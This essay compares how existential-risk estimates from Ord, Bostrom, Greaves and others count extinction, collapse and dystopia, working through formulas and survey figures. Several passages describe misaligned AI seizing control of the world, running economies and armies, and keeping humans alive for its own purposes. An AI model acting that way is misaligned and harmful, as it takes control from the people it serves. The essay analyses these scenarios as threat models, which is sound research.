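# Extinction, unrecoverable collapse and recoverable collapse in estimates of existential risk

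## What a risk budget counts

Existential risk is the probability that a hazard destroys humanity's long-term potential. The hazard might be a nuclear war, a pandemic, or misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend). An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys this potential. It need not kill everyone, because humanity would also lose its potential if a few people survived but never rebuilt civilization.

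Published estimates of existential risk go back decades, but they often cover different outcomes. Aird's (2020) database of these estimates includes one from the philosopher John Leslie, who in 1996 gave humanity perhaps a 70% chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries. It also includes one from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave our present civilization no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. Unlike Leslie, Rees was estimating the chance that civilization would collapse, which people might well survive.

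Some authors draw up a risk budget, a table that gives the probability that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe over a stated period. Readers use these tables to decide what to study and where to give money. But two people who agree on how likely a nuclear war is and how many people it would kill can still rank it very differently if they count different outcomes as existential catastrophes.

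### Ord's table

The best-known risk budget is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, so by about 2120. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through the budget's main rows with him in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in the week the book came out.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
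|---|---|
| Unaligned (misaligned) AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
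| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to about 19%. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes an existential catastrophe is about 18%, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Misaligned AI makes up more than half of the sum, and nuclear war about 0.5%.

Ord presents these as his own judgments. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he tried to keep the table separate from the scientific figures in the book, such as the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth. He gave numbers because words like "serious" or "severe" could mean one in a million to one reader and one in ten to another. In the caption, he warns that the table shows only the right order of magnitude and that each entry "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

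Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that too confident, and thought the order of magnitude might be wrong for some hazards. If the estimates are off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the risk from AI is still at least ten times the risk from nuclear war (1 in 30 against 1 in 333), but AI and engineered pandemics could change places in the ranking. If they are off by up to a factor of ten, the risks from AI and nuclear war could both be 1 in 100.

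Ord's total of 1 in 6 also includes his expectation that near misses with AI and biotechnology will frighten people into acting. If the world carried on mostly ignoring the risks, his guess would be about 1 in 3.

He dates a catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, which can be long before the deaths. If warming passed a point this century that made an unrecoverable collapse certain three centuries later, that collapse would belong in the climate row.

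The numbers also reflect Ord's views in 2020. The table gives climate change and nuclear war the same value, but in *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling. He judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

### The outcomes a hazard can lead to

Ord's 1 in 6 is the chance that humanity fails to get through the century "with our potential intact", whether because it has died out, because civilization has collapsed irrevocably, or through something similar. People often take it for the chance that everyone dies. Ord gave this explanation to Wiblin, who had read Ord's table of risks aloud to him and described the entries as chances of human extinction. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives the table's nuclear row as the chance of a war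 "ending humanity". Stern (2023), *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, has the extinction reading in the headline, although the article begins from Ord's "existential catastrophe".

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent result: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world with civilization in a terrible form. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition Ord adapted, classifies them somewhat differently. Distinguishing five outcomes helps in comparing hazards.

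Extinction is the death of all human beings. An engineered virus would cause extinction if it killed everyone, including people on islands, at polar stations and in submarines.

In an unrecoverable collapse, civilization ends worldwide and the survivors never rebuild it. Suppose a large nuclear war brings on a nuclear winter, years of cold and crop failure caused by soot from burned cities. Scattered bands live through it by foraging, and their descendants go on foraging for thousands of years until some later disaster kills them all.

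In a recoverable collapse, civilization also falls worldwide, but when the cold lifts the survivors plant crops again, and their descendants eventually rebuild cities, states and industry.

Historians apply the word "collapse" to single societies, such as the Roman Empire, whose fall left China and the Americas untouched. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he means something much more severe, a world with no civilization anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. He noted that researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, have used a less severe definition, a fall to a pre-industrial world. The choice of definition affects the estimates because a fall to the year 1500 is easier to cause than a fall to the Stone Age, and probably easier to recover from.

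In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives but is permanently stuck in a form with little or no value. For example, a totalitarian world government might use surveillance and indoctrination so thorough that no revolt could succeed, and it would have no foreign rivals to push it towards change.

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose any real influence over the future. AI systems might run the economy and the armies and keep humans alive for their own purposes. Such a life could be comfortable, so it makes sense to distinguish this outcome from dystopia. Ord has no separate category for it, but he regards loss of control to AI as an existential catastrophe because the future would then follow the machines' goals and people would exist only to serve them.

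Global catastrophe is a looser term that covers disasters of worldwide scale. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, notes that the term has no single precise definition and that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. A recoverable collapse would be a global catastrophe, probably the worst in history, but not an existential one.

Other risk budgets count different outcomes, which makes their estimates hard to compare, as the nuclear entries in Aird's database show. Respondents to a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction from nuclear wars by 2100. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong in 2015 put the risk from nuclear war at 0.005% over a hundred years, counting both extinction and collapse without recovery. Ord, who also counts dystopia, puts it at 0.1%. If these people agreed about the facts, the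 survey's figure would be the lowest, since extinction is the narrowest category. It is ten times the next highest, so they disagree about nuclear war as well as about what to count.

### A formula for each row

The following expression gives a hazard's contribution to existential risk:

P × (x + c(1 − r) + d)

P is the chance that the hazard occurs in the period. The other letters describe what happens if it does:

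- x is the chance that it kills everyone;
- c is the chance that it ends civilization but leaves survivors;
- r is the chance that those survivors, or their descendants, rebuild;
- d is the chance that civilization stands but control of it is lost for good, which takes in both unrecoverable dystopia and permanent disempowerment.

The cases x, c and d are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. The remainder is the chance that the hazard occurs and civilization continues under human control.

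Multiplying out the middle term gives c − c × r. The expression subtracts c × r, the chance of a recoverable collapse, because existential risk is defined as the risk of permanent loss, and descendants who rebuild regain their long-term future. In the introduction to his book, Ord sets aside "new dark ages", terrible though they would be, because the loss would not be permanent. The expression does not count deaths before the recovery, even if there are billions of them.

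Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of occurring and, if it occurs, a 20% chance of ending civilization. It has no chance of killing everyone or leaving a lasting tyranny, and after a collapse there is a 95% chance that survivors rebuild. The chance of a worldwide collapse is 2%, or 1 in 50. The hazard contributes only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, to existential risk, because a collapse that survivors recover from isn't counted.

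This calculation depends on r, about which there is very little agreement. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others think there is a 90% chance that humanity would not recover. The invented hazard contributes 1 in 50,000 under the first figure and about 1 in 56 under the second. Ord treats unrecoverable collapse as a real possibility but does not put much weight on any particular number.

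His own test also differs slightly from the formula. He counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe if the survivors are more likely to go extinct than to return to civilization. The formula has no such threshold, so a collapse with a 60% chance of recovery still contributes its 40% chance of no recovery.

Ord's nuclear row fits the expression. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, which gives 1 in 1,000. The 2% is the value of the whole bracket, and he does not say how much of it is x and how much is c(1 − r). By his numbers, 98 of every 100 full-scale nuclear wars would not end humanity's potential, so the row does not count them.

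For AI, Ord multiplies a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Comparing this 20% with the 2% in his nuclear estimate is misleading, because the AI P is the chance of an invention, while the nuclear P is the chance of an event that is already a disaster. If P were instead the chance of an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI seizes decisive control over the world, it would be far smaller and the bracket far closer to 1, but the product would be the same. Ord also told the interviewers that he was not claiming AI as an extinction risk, because a system that went badly wrong might have reasons to keep people around. Much of the AI row may therefore belong in d, a term that plays no visible part in his account of nuclear war.

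It is not entirely clear which AI failures the row includes. Aird points out that Ord mostly describes a system that seizes power, but also mentions people gradually handing over more decisions and humans deliberately misusing powerful systems. Ord does not say whether the 1 in 10 covers these. Dystopia raises a similar problem because it is an outcome that several hazards could lead to, yet Ord also lists "dystopian scenarios" as a hazard in the row for other human-made risks, next to nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets.

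The expression also leaves out how one hazard affects the others. A risk factor raises total existential risk by making other hazards more likely or harder to handle, and Ord estimates some of these separately. His row for climate change is 0.1%, but he guesses that removing it from the next century altogether would lower total risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, partly because nations would have more goodwill for dealing with other problems. He estimates that war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to total risk, at least ten times the nuclear row.

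### The pattern in the rows

Ord gives nuclear war and natural pandemics low estimates because he expects people to survive them and thinks civilization would have a fair prospect of recovering if it did collapse. His estimate for misaligned AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war because he sees a substantial chance that humanity would not regain control of its future, even if people survived.

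Pandemics fall on both sides of this divide. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and the risk from engineered ones at 1 in 30, more than three hundred times higher. He attributes the gap to the fact that evolution does not select germs for killing their hosts, whereas a person who designs one may be trying to kill everybody. He expects little of the 1 in 30 to come from laboratory research that makes existing diseases somewhat worse, since the results stay close to the wild strains. He also expects more of it to come from small groups who want to end humanity than from states preparing for war.

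Koehler suggested to Ord that the hazards ranked highest are the ones with the least precedent. Ord agreed that there was a strong connection, mainly because a long record provides evidence that catastrophes are rare. Humanity has lived through some 2,000 centuries of natural pandemics but only a few decades with nuclear weapons, and it has never shared the planet with anything more intelligent than itself. Some of the gap between the nuclear and AI estimates may therefore come from how little anyone knows about AI, and not from any finding about who would be left alive or in charge.

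## The view that permanent loss is what counts

The rule that keeps recoverable collapse out of Ord's table goes back to Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) measures the size of a danger by its scope, which is how many people it threatens, and its intensity, which is how badly it would affect each of them. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes a grid of six boxes.

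People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least find ways to cope with it. A terminal disaster kills them, or cripples them for good, so that they lose most of their chance of living the life they want. For one person, death, permanent severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison are all terminal. For a people, so are genocide and permanent enslavement. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

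A disaster is endurable if people can undo the loss. Surviving it is not enough, since a life sentence counts as terminal alongside death. Bostrom's endurable global disasters include a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, and a worldwide dark age that eventually ends. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that the same events could be terminal for a persecuted minority. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the targeted cities, but he did not count it as an existential risk because humanity as a whole would keep its potential.

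### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes and adapted the names from a poem by T. S. Eliot.

- A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life.
- In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity can never reach "posthumanity", his word for a society whose members have far greater abilities and far longer lives than people have now.
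- In a shriek, a posthuman society does come about, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization changes gradually and irrevocably until almost nothing of value remains.

Bostrom's list of bangs included all-out nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and genetically engineered disease. He ordered the list roughly by how likely each danger was to cause extinction, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. Nuclear war came second, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. Superintelligence came fourth and engineered disease fifth. Ord's table, published eighteen years later, puts nuclear war far below both superintelligence and engineered disease.

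Bostrom ranked nuclear war so high partly because he required little certainty. He argued that a war poses an existential risk if nobody can be sure it would spare humanity. Scientists did not understand the climatic effects well, and future arms races could produce bigger arsenals than those of the Cold War. Survivors living in Stone Age conditions might be no harder to wipe out than any other animal species. He even counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people feared at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

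Bostrom also counted nuclear war as a possible cause of a crunch, if people survived it but never got back to today's technology, perhaps because their ancestors had used up the easily available resources. He listed superintelligence again among the shrieks, as a machine that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was mistakenly given. So each hazard had one outcome that killed everyone and one that did not. Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking, but he thought the shrieks had substantial probability. He gave no figures for either judgment.

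### What happened to collapse in 2013

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the grid by replacing intensity with severity, which can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing disaster causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. He also added two grades of scope that measure time: trans-generational, for disasters that affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational, for those that affect all or almost all future generations. Existential risks are those that are both crushing and pan-generational.

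The new grid has a better place for a thousand-year collapse than the old one, where it would have been in the same box as economic recessions and moderate global warming. In the new grid, such a collapse is trans-generational and, for most of its victims, crushing, but still not existential.

Bostrom also redefined the four classes in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve.

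- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets to technological maturity, but the result has only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put it right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

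Permanent stagnation has three subtypes. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. A stable world regime could cause this by blocking further technological change and using surveillance and drugs to hold on to power. In a recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers for a very long time, until humanity dies out without reaching maturity.

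In 2002, Bostrom wrote that nobody could be completely certain that civilization would rise again after a collapse. In 2013, he started from the assumption that it probably would, even after a collapse caused by a global thermonuclear war. Anyone who thinks a collapse would be permanent therefore has to explain what would prevent recovery. Bostrom suggested that the disaster might permanently destroy some resource the survivors need, that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or that someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and nobody could then erase that discovery from human knowledge. It isn't obvious that a nuclear war would do any of these things, so by this standard, an argument that it is an existential risk mainly has to show why the survivors would fail to recover.

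He was also doubtful about recurrent collapse. It needs a cause strong enough to bring down global civilization but too weak to kill everyone, and that cause must strike again after each recovery, even though conditions differ and the rebuilders can try to learn from their predecessors. If each cycle had a 10% chance of breaking the pattern, upwards or downwards, the chance that it lasted through twenty cycles would be about 12%. Still, the subtype shows that a recoverable collapse can be part of an existential catastrophe, because civilization recovers from every collapse except perhaps the last and still makes no lasting progress.

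The 2013 scheme also affects how to classify a catastrophe in which an AI kills every human being. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Read literally, these definitions would count such an AI as part of humanity, so the outcome would be a flawed realization and not human extinction. One of his examples of flawed realization is a world in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no consciousness, so the future is rich and capable but nobody is there to enjoy it.

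This difference matters because extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, while flawed realization involves a value judgment, as Bostrom acknowledges. Two people could agree completely about what an AI would do with the world and still disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe. Similarly, Ord would count digital successors as humanity's heirs if they could fulfil its potential, but not if they had very little value.

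### Why permanence should matter so much

The simplest argument for sorting disasters by permanence is that the future could contain an enormous number of people. Bostrom conservatively assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which would allow at least 10^16 human lives. On this estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. His other estimates, which include settling space and running minds on computers, are far higher.

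On the same assumptions, a collapse lasting ten thousand years would take up one part in 100,000 of the available time. If it killed five billion people, they would be one in two million of the lives the future could hold. Bostrom writes that even a delay of several million years in reaching a good future is brief on this scale.

Bostrom turns this into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would be "OK" in this sense if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. He offers the rule as a way for people who want to help humanity as a whole to set priorities, but not as an absolute, since he says there are clearly other moral ends.

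This argument rests on three assumptions about value: that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it doesn't matter when people live. People who reject these assumptions can still have reasons to care about permanent loss. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owed loyalty to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. Ord appeals to a partnership between generations, each of which inherits from the past and passes that inheritance on. He argues that a generation that failed to pass it on, after some ten thousand had succeeded, would be the worst of all.

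These reasons distinguish permanent from temporary loss less sharply than the arithmetic does. A generation that let civilization fall would arguably have failed to pass on its inheritance even if people rebuilt civilization two thousand years later.

One weakness of the arithmetic is that it assumes humanity has a good chance of reaching that long future. If existential risk stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity could expect to last about 600 years. With ten billion people alive at a time, each living for eighty years, there would be about 75 billion future lives, and a disaster that killed five billion people would take the equivalent of one-fifteenth of that total. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he thinks the present level of risk can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either fail or reduce the risk. The case for ignoring recoverable losses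 is strong if he is right to hope that humanity will reduce it, and much weaker if risk is likely to stay high.

### Ord's version and the problem of learning

Ord explains potential as the set of futures that humanity could still bring about. Extinction reduces the set to a single future, since nobody would be left to make choices. An irrevocable collapse reduces it to a few meagre ones. In a lasting dystopia, political or economic systems restrict humanity to a bad part of what was once possible. The three categories in Ord's book follow from this, since each is a kind of future that humanity could get locked into.

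In a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, Ord explained why he groups these outcomes even though they are very different to live through. They all require the same method, because humanity can't let even one of them happen, so it can't learn by trial and error and has to act in advance. His example of a catastrophe without extinction or collapse was a Nazi empire that lasted a thousand years and then perhaps a million. In Bostrom's 2002 paper, a similar empire that lasts only a decade is an endurable risk.

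Bostrom had made the same point about learning. People developed their instincts and institutions for handling danger by repeatedly living through fires, epidemics, accidents and wars. They would get no second attempt after an existential catastrophe. Milder events sometimes help, as when small asteroid impacts let scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but he noted that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

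The survivors of an unrecoverable collapse could learn what had gone wrong but would have no way to use the lesson, whereas people rebuilding after a recoverable collapse could, at least in principle, do better. Bostrom thought that a great but non-existential catastrophe might even boost efforts to prevent existential risk, though he called it the worst possible way for people to concentrate their minds.

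Ord's three categories do not match either of Bostrom's schemes exactly. The table shows roughly how they line up.

| Outcome | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden disaster kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction | World without humans |
| Civilization falls and never returns | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | World without civilization |
| Civilization keeps falling and recovering until humanity dies out | No separate entry | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) | No separate entry |
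| A stable regime stops progress for good | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Civilization in a terrible form |
| A misaligned superintelligence takes over and pursues its own goals | Shriek, or bang if it kills everyone | Flawed realization, on a literal reading | Depends on who survives, and how |

Every outcome in the table has to be permanent, so each entry depends on a claim about the very long run. For unrecoverable collapse, the LA Review of Books gives Ord's example of a catastrophe that brings down civilization and also ruins the environment, which partly provides the explanation Bostrom asks for.

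### How recoverable collapse comes back in

A recoverable collapse adds nothing directly to an estimate of existential risk, but it could leave people less able to deal with other hazards. Ord's concept of a risk factor can cover effects like this. He measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed from the coming century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing the chance of war between great powers would cut the total by something like a tenth, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 percentage points. His estimate for nuclear war is so small that nearly all of this reduction must come from other hazards.

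His figure is for the threat of great-power war in general and is not an estimate of the harm from a collapse. But the formula for a hazard's row can be extended in the same spirit by adding

P × c × r × k

where P × c × r is the chance of a recoverable collapse, and k is the extra chance that humanity later loses its potential because it went through one. Take the invented hazard from the previous section, with a 10% chance of occurring, a 20% chance of ending civilization if it does, and a 95% chance of recovery after that. The chance of a recoverable collapse is 1.9%. If k were 5 percentage points, the new term would be 0.095%, almost as large as the 0.1% that the hazard contributes directly. Nobody has a good estimate of k. It could even be negative, if the rebuilders were more careful than their ancestors.

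Ord's measure would also miss much of this effect because it covers only the next hundred years. If recovery took three centuries, the rebuilt world would face its extra risk after that period had ended. Meanwhile, a collapsed world would probably not be building advanced AI, the largest risk in Ord's estimate. A worldwide collapse could therefore lower the century's total risk even if it worsened humanity's long-term prospects.

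Ord is sceptical of scenarios in which two rare disasters combine, because if two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. He gave the interviewers the example of a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that would multiply another risk by ten. If that other risk is natural pandemics, at 1 in 10,000, the warming adds only about 1 in 22,000 to the total risk. A factor matters far more if it affects the biggest risks. Ord thought that even ordinary climate change might strain governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth, which on his figures would add more than a percentage point to the total.

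He says researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of risk factors and the collapse of civilization. So people who count only permanent losses can still disagree about how much a temporary collapse matters.

Risk factors also make a budget harder to read. They overlap, so removing one changes how much removing another would lower the risk, and their sizes don't have to add up to the total. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that the concept was dangerous because almost anything worthwhile, including better education, might lower existential risk a little, and people could use that to justify work they already wanted to do.

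### Losing part of the potential

In the cases discussed so far, humanity either keeps its potential or loses nearly all of it. Wiblin raised a case in between, in which severe warming makes 80% of the Earth's habitable surface unusable and the rest can never support more than a billion people. There might then be too few researchers and factories to take technology any further. Ord wasn't convinced. He thought these people could reach at least the level of development that the world had when its population first reached a billion. He expected quite a bit of growth beyond that, because the survivors would have a lot of time and would still know how today's technologies work. He also pointed out that nobody would think civilization impossible on a planet with a third of the Earth's land. He accepted that Wiblin's argument must hold for a small enough population, since ten people could not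 go to space.

Koehler then suggested that people in a smaller world might be less likely ever to leave the Earth. Ord doubted that this would reduce humanity's potential by much. But he granted that if it halved the potential, it would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe, which would change the analysis a bit.

This concession creates a problem for any risk budget that simply counts catastrophes. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of destroying all of humanity's potential and another has a 3% chance of destroying half. The expected loss is 1% of the potential from the first hazard and 1.5% from the second. If only a loss of 90% or more counts as an existential catastrophe, the budget lists the hazards at 1% and zero. If a loss of half is enough, it lists them at 1% and 3%. Neither budget shows that the second hazard is one and a half times as bad.

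Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already noted that potential isn't all or nothing. They began with an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Most of the damage is done when the regime takes over, so Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the existential catastrophe, whereas a definition based on extinction counts the eruption. They then changed the example to give people a slight chance of escape. If the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, Bostrom's definition leaves out something that people have every reason to prevent. If it is one and people later escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

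Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. Suppose a regime takes over, the chance of escape is 1%, and a future under the regime is worth nothing. The takeover destroys 99% of the expected value. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys the remaining expected value. If people do escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it an "existential eucatastrophe", adapting J. R. R. Tolkien's term for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

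Under this definition, whether a collapse is an existential catastrophe depends on how likely recovery was when civilization fell, so a collapse can count even if civilization eventually recovers. Suppose a future without rebuilding is worth almost nothing. If the survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding, the collapse destroys about 5% of expected value and isn't an existential catastrophe. If they have a 10% chance, it destroys about 90% and is one, even if they happen to succeed.

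The philosopher Hilary Greaves compared this approach with several others. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses extinction as the yardstick. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

(expected value lost if C happens) > α × (expected value lost if humanity painlessly goes extinct now)

Here α is the fraction that counts as "large". Greaves says it might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. With α at 50%, a collapse counts roughly when the survivors are more likely to fail than to rebuild, which is close to Ord's test. A collapse with a 40% chance of recovery would count with α at 50% but not at 90%.

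Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value that an event actually destroys instead of by expected value. Nobody could be sure, at the time, whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe, since it might turn out to be short-lived. Trivial events could also qualify, because helping someone across the road might affect who is later born, and one of those people might become a permanent dictator.

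Greaves also questions what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the arrival of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling wouldn't reduce humanity's potential at all, because the best future would still be possible. Ord refers instead to the best "realistically realizable" worlds, but Greaves argues that any line between realistic and merely conceivable futures has to depend on their probabilities, which leads back to expected value. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course also fails. Many of the scenarios that worry people, including permanent dictatorship, are bad because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value.

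Permanence is less fundamental when catastrophes are judged by expected value. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which the world returns to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, even though it would be over by 2200. She suggests that a definition could require permanence to exclude such cases, but for the practical reason that, in the cases people actually worry about, the great losses come from harm that continues throughout the future.

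A recoverable collapse is a more realistic test than the sadist. If the future could hold 10^16 lives, even billions of deaths are a tiny part of the total, and a definition with a permanence condition gives almost the same answer as one without it. If humanity can expect only a few more centuries, the two definitions give different answers. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, an online essay, argues that assumptions of this sort began as heuristics, became fixed in the vocabulary, and now steer people away from calculating expected value.

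To do that calculation, a risk budget would need to multiply the chance of each outcome by the share of humanity's potential it destroys. Extinction would usually have a weight of 1, and the shrunken Earth in Koehler's example might have one half. The weight for permanent disempowerment would depend on how good the future could be without humans in charge. Greaves points out that a takeover by AI without feelings need not be an existential catastrophe even if humanity died out, because the AI might create many other beings with good lives.

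## The view that only extinction should be counted

Weighting each outcome by the share of humanity's potential it destroys would take a lot of guesswork. A much simpler budget would list only the chance that each hazard kills everyone. The practical argument for this is stronger than the moral one.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The moral argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He ranked the 99% war as worse than peace and the 100% war as worse still, then asked which of the two differences is greater. Parfit expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, which accounts for almost all the deaths. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

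He pointed out that civilization is only a few thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. If humanity survives, its history so far may be a tiny fraction of its total history. With today's population of about eight billion, a war that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive. Killing them too would raise the death toll by only 1%, but it would also prevent all their possible descendants from existing. On Bostrom's conservative figure of 10^16 future lives, about 125 million future lives would be lost for each of those 80 million deaths.

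Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that future people would have had. Others care more about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and extinction would end all of these. Someone who thinks that only harm to people already alive matters would disagree, since on that view the last step only adds another 80 million deaths.

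Parfit's comparison gives limited support to a budget that counts only extinction, because it relies on the surviving 1% carrying human history forward. If those 80 million people never rebuilt civilization, most of the loss would already have happened in the war that killed the other 99%, and the further loss from the survivors' deaths would be fairly small. His argument is a good reason to separate extinction from recoverable collapse, as Bostrom and Ord also do, but not to ignore unrecoverable collapse.

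### Why extinction is easier to count

The practical argument is that extinction is a definite event, because it has happened only if nobody is left alive. An extinction-only budget includes only P × x, the chance that the hazard occurs and kills everyone, so it doesn't require an estimate of r, the chance that survivors rebuild.

Counting only extinction also avoids having to decide what a good future looks like. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, notes that Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development" is open to interpretation. Critics have argued that Bostrom's own vision of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism, the hope that technology will radically extend human abilities, and that most people alive today wouldn't share that vision. People who disagree about transhumanism can still agree on whether humans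 are extinct. But they may not agree on how much extinction matters, because Parfit's ranking depends on the future being worth having.

The wider categories make some published estimates hard to interpret. One entry in Aird's database gives at least a 0.3% chance of a "civilization-ending nuclear war" in the next century. The source article is mostly about extinction, and Aird couldn't tell whether the number referred to extinction or the end of civilization. Another entry puts the chance of humanity "not surviving AI" between a third and a half, but it is unclear whether this includes futures in which people survive without control.

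Forecasting extinction requires a working definition, and forecasters have used different ones. The forecasting website Metaculus has published an 18% chance that a catastrophe this century will kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, and a 3.7% chance of "near or complete" extinction, defined as the death of at least 95% of the population within 25 years. That could leave 400 million people, roughly as many as lived in the fourteenth century, so the 3.7% doesn't belong in an extinction-only estimate of existential risk.

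### The 2008 survey

If a question is only about deaths, the same people can estimate the chances of several levels of severity. In an early example, the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guesses at the chance that various hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The table gives the median answers for four of the hazards.

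| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction as a share of the billion-death figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 100 |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | All of it |

Of the four risks, a natural pandemic is the most likely to kill a million people and the least likely to kill everyone. Its estimated probability falls by a factor of 1,200 between those two outcomes, compared with 30 for nuclear war, 15 for engineered disease and 2 for superintelligent AI. The AI estimate is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. AI is therefore the least likely of the four to kill a million people but the most likely to cause extinction.

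The matching medians for AI suggest that respondents thought a superintelligent system that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone else too. The medians don't prove this, because they come from separate questions and could match even if few respondents gave the same answer to both.

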